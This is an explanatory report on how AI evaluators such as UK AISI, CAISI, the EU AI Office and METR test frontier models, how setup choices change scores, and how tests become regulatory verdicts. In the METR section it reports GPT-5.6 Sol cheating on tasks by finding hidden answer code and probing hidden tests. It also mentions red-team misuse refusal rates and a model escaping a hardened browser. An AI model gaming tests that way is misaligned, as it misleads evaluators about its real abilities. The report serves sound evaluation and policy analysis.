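The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. It uses tasks that each test a specific skill, and "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. It also publishes Inspect, a software toolkit for running evaluations, which CAISI and South Korea's institute have used.

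The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It relies more than CAISI or UK AISI on tests that companies run, which makes it closer to a drug regulator reading a dossier. The EU's code of practice requires these tests to be valid and reproducible, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of public evaluators. The best-documented example of the AI Office's own testing is a joint exercise from 2025, in which it ran tests that others had designed.

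### Which version, and with which safeguards

A model's name does not fully identify what an evaluator tested. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, listed the model's version, the hardware and the quantisation (storing the numbers inside a model less precisely to save memory) among the details that can change a score.

A closed model runs only on systems its developer controls, so evaluators depend on the developer for access. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but evaluators then have to decide how to run it. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings. It then checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a set of difficult science questions.

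Many developers also put safeguards around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. An evaluator can leave these on to measure what an ordinary user could obtain, or switch them off to measure what the model can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading American models. The two bodies tested the American models with system-level safeguards disabled. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An evaluator who used the public versions might have found the American models less helpful to an attacker than Kimi K3, even though the American models had much greater underlying abilities.

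Even occasional refusals can affect a model's score. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, so the institute retried those tasks a few times. Counting each refusal as a failure would have lowered the model's score without showing that it lacked the skill.

### How the harness changes the score

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, time and computing power that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. Much of it depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to a task and controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next.

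One of the largest measured effects comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for one model with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

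| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. It scored higher at the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

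ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models because it treats them all alike. But someone who wants to know the most Astra can do should give more weight to the Provider Adapter figure, since a model that loses its earlier reasoning may fail at a game it could otherwise solve. NAAIMES similarly recommends that evaluators always score outputs in a comparable way, but lets them tailor prompts and settings to a model when they want to find its best performance.

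Mixing harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the official harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make its claim more believable.

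### Attempts and computing budgets

Models don't behave identically each time, so the number of attempts matters. If a model succeeds with probability s on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds at a task in 10 per cent of attempts has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 65 per cent chance in ten. One evaluator might report a 10 per cent success rate, while another, counting any success as a pass, reports that the model can do the task.

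UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 by giving it ten attempts to attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. An evaluator could fairly report either that the model gets about halfway on average or that it can attack a small, weakly defended network from start to finish.

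Ten runs are too few to make the second finding reliable. Suppose Kimi K3's true completion rate is 10 per cent. An evaluator doing ten runs would have a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no completions. If two evaluators each did ten runs with exactly the same setup, there would be about a 45 per cent chance (2 × 0.35 × 0.65) that one would see the model complete the attack and the other would not, purely by luck.

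Results can also depend on the computing budget. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, in each attempt. For two fairly weak models in 2025, public evaluators found that doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. That may not apply to stronger models. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unsigned summary of later UK AISI tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of 32 steps in a network attack, but 15.6 with extended time. If those figures are right, evaluators who keep a budget that was ample for one generation of models could seriously underestimate the next.

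### What counts as a success

Evaluators can also get very different results from the same runs. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol often succeeded in ways that METR considered cheating. In one task it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

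| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate. That makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work as instructed, but it probably underestimates ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success probably overestimates ability, because finding the answer to a programming task is much easier than writing the program. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate.

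METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measure. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. Without usable data of its own, this independent evaluator relied partly on the company's results, as drug regulators do. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator using different wording might see less cheating.

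Automated scoring adds another source of variation. Evaluators often use a second AI model to judge the first because human experts can't read thousands of transcripts. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, in a 2025 exercise covering data leaks and fraud, two such judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time. For most languages the AI judges were more lenient, because they missed inconsistencies that people noticed. An evaluator who used only AI judges could therefore report safer behaviour than one who used human reviewers.

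### Two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI and UK AISI have each published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a gap of four to seven months, but the two bodies measured different things.

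| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics | Cyber only |
| Tests | Nine benchmarks | 70 narrow tasks and several cyber ranges |
| Limit per cyber task | 1 million weighted tokens | 2.5 million tokens for each of five attempts; 100 million for a range |
| Compared with | Leading American models | Leading closed models |
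| Gap for V4 Pro | About 8 months | 5 months on narrow tasks; apparently more than 7 on the main range |

The headline figure of four to seven months covers two models, and both ends of it come from GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. UK AISI found V4 Pro comparable on narrow tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the strongest model on cyber tasks. V4 Pro's gap on that test must therefore be more than seven months, which is compatible with CAISI's estimate of eight. UK AISI treated the range results as weaker evidence because it had far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

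CAISI did not publish a separate gap for cyber skills. It ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 security challenges in its cyber benchmark and used a statistical model to estimate a score of 32 per cent for the whole set. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, scored the same, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent. V4 Pro was well behind the strongest models on this benchmark, but the scores can't be converted directly into a gap in months like UK AISI's, because the two institutes used different tasks and budgets.

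The way CAISI combined its benchmarks also affects the answer. It borrowed a method from educational testing, called item response theory, that estimates a model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the version CAISI used, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI gave each of its five areas equal weight when it fitted this statistical model. An evaluator that cared mainly about cyberattacks would give them more weight and might find a different gap, even with the same answers.

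CAISI's report also shows how much the choice of tasks matters. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On one public mathematics test, it scored 97 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that favoured its model, or the model may have seen similar public questions in training. Or V4 Pro may be better at mathematics than at long programming tasks.

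CAISI says it fixed its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects against choosing tests to produce a desired answer. Readers could still suspect bias, because CAISI (2026) said in a statement on its international work that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", and a large American lead over China might seem to serve those interests. If an evaluator in another country ran the same private tests, readers would have less need to trust CAISI.

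### What the joint exercises found

The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published exercises in which members tested models together.

In the first joint test, from November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an older model, Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore's score on school mathematics problems was initially 89.9 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent for the US. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to token limits and the way their software extracted answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent. On a reading test, the American score was 82.7 per cent and the British one 73.3 per cent, mainly because the US team had put more work into its prompts. Debugging could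 fix the unintended technical differences behind the mathematics gap, but not the reading gap, because the teams had deliberately chosen different prompts.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Singapore ran the tests for ten languages on its own platform and created the guide for reviewers, while institutes such as Kenya's annotated the answers in their own languages. This was a sensible way to share language skills, but it provides little evidence of whether ten institutes working separately would have reached the same scores.

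The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The US did not take part. For the cyber tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia agreed on a common baseline for two open models, then changed one setting at a time. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), describes what happened:

- **Task set.** This had by far the largest effect. In one comparison, Model E solved about 68 per cent of tasks on the Intercode benchmark and 11 per cent on the harder Cybench.
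- **Prompts.** Extra instructions to reason step by step made no significant difference overall, and scores often fell slightly.
- **Tools.** Removing one tool made little difference to success, because the agents found ways around the loss. But without the Python tool, they used 13 and 120 times as many tokens on Intercode.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random a model's output is. Raising it lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's. UK AISI's shorter account names the models the other way round.
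- **Attempts.** On Intercode, Model F solved 57 per cent of the tasks in some attempts but not others. For Model E the figure was 49 per cent.

The small effects of prompts and tools don't necessarily conflict with ARC Prize's results, because the changes were much milder and the agents still had other ways to do the same work. Preserving a model's reasoning through a long game probably matters more than giving it a second way to run a command. The effect of one setting also depends on the others. With a tight token limit, for example, agents that suddenly needed 120 times as many tokens would have failed far more often.

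The agents ran into bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but an evaluator with fewer bugs in its software might have recorded higher scores.

Joint exercises can't show how often national evaluators would agree if they worked alone. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the third exercise, Kenya designed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran and scored them. The EU AI Office ran tasks it had not designed, which Adan and colleagues call "execution without design". If most members use one institute's tools, they will also share its mistakes, much as countries do when they all rely on one drug regulator. The automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.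 No Indian institute took part, and Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but Kenya did not control the scoring.

### When two institutes built their own tests

Singapore and South Korea have come closer to an independent comparison. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether agents would leak sensitive information during ordinary office tasks, for example by passing an employee's private files to a new colleague. The two countries' institutes used the same three models, twelve scenarios, scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own software for running the agents.

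The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and safely.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are within five percentage points, which is encouraging for two separately built systems. In the sixth, Model B on Singapore's scenarios, the gap is 23 points. With 60 runs at each institute, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 100 comparisons, or about once in 16 sets of six. The gap could be due to chance, but a difference between the two setups seems more likely.

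The institutes got nearly the same data-safety results for Model B in those scenarios. It met every applicable safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's. The gap arose because Model B completed the office work without a mistake in 35 of Singapore's runs but only 21 of Korea's. By that measure, it was the best of the three models in Singapore and the worst in Korea. But it ranked first in both countries on the share of individual correctness criteria met, so the apparent reversal depends partly on whether one small mistake counts as failing the whole task.

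It is unclear which difference in setup caused the gap. Singapore simulated more of the office software, while Korea connected its agents to some live services. The institutes also limited run length differently. In Singapore the simulated user took turns talking with the agent, but in Korea the agent had to call the user as a tool. The institutes had deliberately kept these differences to see whether they mattered. Baek and colleagues concluded that results are hard to reproduce with separately built software, even when the test scenarios are the same.

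### One shared result

UK AISI and CAISI avoided reporting different results for Kimi K3 by publishing a single assessment. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in web browser software into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

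These gaps are large enough that modest differences in setup probably wouldn't change the ranking. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain, because it came from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI and CAISI said that how they had to host the model limited which tests they could run. Because the result is shared, outsiders also can't tell whether the two institutes would have reached it separately, just as they couldn't measure how often two drug agencies agree if the agencies issued one joint review.

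The network's members discussed their new guidance in Seoul in July 2026 and plan further work on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the guidance, evaluators should record each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. That should make gaps like the one between Singapore and Korea easier to trace. But the guidance covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their abilities. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards and how to interpret results, and covers agents only briefly.

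## From test results to a verdict on an AI model

Two evaluators could run identical tests, get the same scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. A score doesn't show how much damage a model could do outside the test. Someone has to judge that, compare the answer with a rule and decide what to do. The drug agencies disagreed over judgements of this kind, and companies and governments had to make similar ones about AI models in 2026.

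### Tests that stand in for harm

Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model helps terrorists build a biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks that resemble part of the harm. Drug companies similarly use a proxy when they measure amyloid instead of symptoms.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the proxies the company used for a model it released in two forms that June. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, with its biology and cyber safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners, and offered the same model with safeguards on to everyone else as Claude Fable 5.

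The strongest sign of danger came from an exercise about a crop disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that people without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce such plans.

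One evaluator could conclude that the model had made up for missing expertise and would do the same for a team designing a weapon. Another could object that every team used the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Even if specialist knowledge never mattered for this task, with or without AI, two generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The teams also produced only plans and did not grow any crops. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check in practice whether the model's biological designs would work, and it calls good results on its sequence-design tests "necessary but insufficient" signs of the ability to design new biological sequences.

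This resembles the dispute over aducanumab, except that trust in the proxy has the opposite effect. Officials who trusted amyloid as a surrogate had a reason to approve the drug, because the surrogate predicted a benefit, whereas a biology test predicts harm, so evaluators who trust it have a reason to restrict the model. An agency that accepts indirect evidence would therefore be lenient with drugs and strict with AI models.

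Cyber tests come closer to the harm itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the browser test that UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3. Astra might have seen some answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer the browser was running on. These were working attacks on real software, so evaluators have less reason to doubt that the skill is real. They could still disagree about how much it would help an attacker against a power company whose staff were watching for intruders.

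### Where the thresholds leave room

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that should trigger safeguards or a pause. The leading AI companies write their own.

A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic adds that the model would have to let a well-resourced team do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

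Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, although it thinks that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because a model can help a team without replacing its missing specialist. If a team had a 5 per cent chance of success alone, 15 per cent with the model and 60 per cent with the specialist, the model would triple the team's chance of success but still help far less than the specialist.

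Another evaluator could accept all of Anthropic's results and reach the opposite verdict by reading the definition more loosely. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 may now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It judged that the model fell below the threshold mainly because the model rarely produced new ideas and had poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out plans after noticing their flaws. An evaluator who expected a skilled team to supply the ideas and judgement would give these weaknesses less weight.

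OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks has two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one:

- It can develop working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

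The first condition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI describes expert-led sessions attacking one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. The company also explains its verdict by saying that Astra can do such work "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly easier to satisfy than no human intervention. OpenAI's conclusion may well be right, but an evaluator who read the definition literally could ask for more evidence.

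### Who has to prove what

OpenAI acted before it had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced that it believed Astra had crossed the threshold.

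In August, then, OpenAI counted doubt against the model. Anthropic, by contrast, left Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold, although it placed the model near that threshold and called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Its lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. For CB-1, Anthropic does count doubt against the model, and would class it as over the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

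| Threshold and date | How the company treated doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1, June 2026 | Against the model | Treated as crossed |
| Anthropic CB-2, June 2026 | In the model's favour | Not crossed, but close |
| OpenAI Critical cyber, August 2026 | Against the model | Not ruled out; precautions taken |
| OpenAI Critical cyber, September 2026 | Less important after further tests | Crossed |

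Neither company published a probability. But suppose two evaluators both estimated a 40 per cent chance that a model was over a threshold. An evaluator that acted on any chance above 5 per cent would restrict the model, while one that waited for 50 per cent would not.

The two companies judged different models and different dangers, so their decisions aren't a real split verdict. Their actions also differed less than their wording. Anthropic added new biology safeguards to Fable 5 even though it had judged that the model didn't cross the CB-2 threshold, and OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In September Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that an updated model, Mythos 5.1, was also below CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards on the public version.

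Both companies were also judging their own products. An outside evaluator with nothing to sell might place the burden of proof elsewhere, and European rules already try to assign it. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign it to send the AI Office a detailed justification for regarding a general-purpose AI model's risks as acceptable. They must include a safety margin, partly in case their tests missed some of what the model can do. A company therefore can't rely only on a lack of proof that its model is dangerous. But each company still chooses its own risk levels, so two signatories could justify different decisions about equally capable models.

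### What each body may decide

CAISI tests models before release, but it can't license or ban them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to create a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly rules out using the framework to require a government licence.

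Ten days later the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, restricted two models by another route, export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling access to both. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order. The department later allowed release to named partners, and it ended the controls on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports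 that Anthropic had added more safeguards.

That was closer to a refusal followed by a conditional approval than anything CAISI can do on its own. It was also harder to assess than the CHMP's decision on lecanemab. The CHMP published its reasons and its members' dissent, so outsiders could see that the members disagreed more about values than about data. Without the Commerce Department's reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether officials distrusted Anthropic's tests, its safeguards or its customers.

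UK AISI is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand access to a model or stop its release. It can publish its findings, advise ministers and warn the developer. A developer that wants UK AISI's cooperation or good opinion may follow its warnings, but the law doesn't require this.

The European Commission has much stronger powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access for evaluations, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it doesn't approve models in advance, and it intends to try technical discussions with the company first.

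The EU requires stronger evidence to act on a risk than to raise an alert about it. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows a scientific panel to alert the AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The panel could therefore be right to raise an alert even if the Commission is right not to act on it. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. Eisai similarly offered controls on who could receive lecanemab.

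The Commission may not be able to use these powers often. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. An office with few evaluators has a practical reason to save its formal powers for obvious cases, even if its legal test would let it act sooner.

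These differences in mandate affect how a body weighs false alarms against missed dangers. A false alarm from an adviser may delay a developer by a few weeks, but an authority that recalls a model can interrupt thousands of businesses, so it has good reason to want stronger evidence. A body responsible for national security may also worry more about missing a danger than a body that must promote trade does.

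### One model, two evaluators

In a hypothetical case, two evaluators, North and South, each advise a government that can restrict AI models. They accept the same test results for one model, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten runs and broke into one hardened browser with no human help.

They could disagree immediately over OpenAI's definition. North might decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold because one browser isn't "many" systems and no one was defending the simulated network. South might count the network attack as meeting the second condition. Suppose they set aside the wording and agree that there is a 20 per cent chance that an unrestricted release would do more harm than good.

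Suppose the loss from withholding a model worth releasing is 1. North puts the loss from releasing a dangerous model at 3, and South puts it at 8. By the threshold formula used for drugs, North should withhold a model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent, and South should withhold it if the chance is above 1/(1 + 8), or about 11 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent, North would release the model and South would not.

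A conditional verdict adds a third choice. The developer could offer the public a filtered version and give the full one only to vetted security teams. Suppose these restrictions lose 30 per cent of the benefit of a safe model. The table shows the expected losses if they prevent 90 per cent of the harm from a dangerous model, and if they prevent only 20 per cent.

| Decision | North | South |
|---|---|---|
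| Release without restrictions | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Withhold | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Restrict, preventing 90% of the harm | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Restrict, preventing 20% of the harm | 0.72 | 1.52 |

If the restrictions work well, both evaluators choose them, even though they still disagree about how bad a mistake would be. Lecanemab's narrower indication made agreement easier in much the same way. If the restrictions barely work, North again releases the model without restrictions and South withholds it.

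The evaluators could also disagree about how well the restrictions work. If North believes they prevent 90 per cent of the harm and South believes they prevent only half, South's expected loss from restricting the model is 1.04, so it would rather withhold the model. CHMP members similarly disagreed over whether ordinary clinics could manage ARIA.

Restricting access to an AI model is less reliable than narrowing a drug's indication. Doctors can use a blood test to find out whether a patient has two copies of ApoE4, but a developer has no similar way to find out whether a customer intends to attack a hospital, and the customer can lie. Filters can also fail. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick its models into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and there are other safeguards besides refusals,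 but an attacker can keep trying.

Someone may also steal the full model. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting unsafeguarded access to Mythos 5's biological abilities if it made a determined attempt. Users can simply download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. South might therefore accept a conditional release of a closed model but oppose any release of an open-weight model with the same test scores.

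### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The FDA and the European authorities must decide on an application unless the company withdraws it, so outsiders can count their disagreements. AI evaluators rarely have to reach a verdict. One might report a score, another might test only the safeguards, and a third might advise the developer in private. These bodies could disagree deeply about a model, and researchers would still have no conflicting verdicts to count.

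Drug regulators assess benefits as well as harms. AI evaluators test useful skills, but they mostly don't estimate how much a model would help patients, businesses or people defending computer networks. An evaluator that measures only danger can estimate the probability of harm, but it has little basis for estimating the benefits people would lose if a government refused to approve the model. Governments will have to guess at those lost benefits or leave them out, and either could lead them to different verdicts.

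A developer can also alter a model's training, tools or filters within days, whereas an antibody's molecule stays the same after approval, even if doctors learn to use it more safely. Anthropic did some of its biological testing on an earlier version of Mythos 5 and did not directly compare that version with the final one, though it expected the two to have similar abilities. Two evaluators who test a model under the same name a month apart may therefore have tested different products. The European code requires companies to keep their reports current, which helps only if they recognise which changes matter.

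National borders protect people much less from AI than from drugs. If the EU refuses an antibody, European patients mostly avoid its side effects. If one country blocks a model, criminals elsewhere can still use it to attack that country's hospitals. Suppose 70 per cent of the harm that South fears would reach it from abroad whatever it did. Withholding the model would then prevent only 2.4 of the possible loss of 8. Free release would have an avoidable expected loss of 0.48, compared with 0.80 for withholding, so South would now prefer free release to a ban, although it thinks the model is just as dangerous as before. Restricting the model at home would still be best if the restrictions worked.

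The developer's home country has more influence than other countries over who can use an AI model. When the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, users everywhere lost access, whereas the FDA can't normally take a medicine away from Europeans. If the developer were American and the US government had already decided to block the model, a disagreement between the American and British evaluators would have less effect on access. Even the developer's own government can do little about an open-weight model that people have already copied.

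The most serious limit is that nobody can run a randomised trial of a catastrophe. Researchers can run trials on smaller questions, such as whether a model helps people plan an experiment better, but the samples are often tiny. In one of Anthropic's chemical-weapons exercises, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Even a much larger study would measure plans or laboratory skills, not mass casualties.

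Evaluators also cannot wait for experience to settle the matter, as the PHOENIX trial did for AMX0035. If each of ten releases carried an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none occurred, and people might take ten safe releases as proof that the cautious evaluator had been wrong. Smaller incidents, such as cyberattacks, can provide some evidence, but they are less informative about biological weapons, for which a lack of incidents may mean only that nobody capable has tried.

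### The argument over an FDA for AI

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that developers should release future models only after the models had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House then scheduled a signing ceremony for an executive order and postponed it the same day because President Trump disliked "certain aspects of it", according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). The order Trump signed in June made review voluntary. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, stressed that the order was not an "FDA for AI" and that it forbade new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

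Supporters of mandatory review argue that a company shouldn't be able to choose whether the government sees a dangerous model. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, adds that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. A commentary in Just Security praised the June order for creating a government benchmark that could show when a model had crossed a dangerous cyber threshold, but argued that the voluntary framework undermined it. These are strong arguments for compulsory access but weaker ones for licensing, because a government could require tests and publish the results without deciding whether to allow release.

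Opponents worry about delay. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that even the 30-day review could delay access to new abilities for companies that depend on frontier models. An FDA review usually takes six to ten months, while Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with a stronger version in about three months. If AI reviews took as long as FDA reviews, people might be using older models with weaker safeguards while a new one was under review. Security teams could also be left waiting while attackers used foreign or stolen models. Mandatory review would probably increase CAISI's workload too, as Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) noted.

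Hassett's phrase also sets a stricter standard than the FDA, which accepts known harms if the benefits outweigh them for a stated use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so an evaluator would have to judge millions of uses together or license some of them separately. Separate licences for advanced biology and cyber work seem more practical, and would closely resemble the restrictions Anthropic and OpenAI have already adopted.

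The US proposals differ most in who would have to prove what. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft Anthropic shared with members of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) covers the most demanding plan.

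| Proposal | Status | What would allow or stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Introduced | The National Security Agency reviews the model within 30 days, or 60 with an extension; the developer must generally follow its recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge to halt the model |
| Jayapal's National AI Charter Act | Framework, not yet a bill | High-risk systems must demonstrate safety in government test facilities and obtain federal approval |

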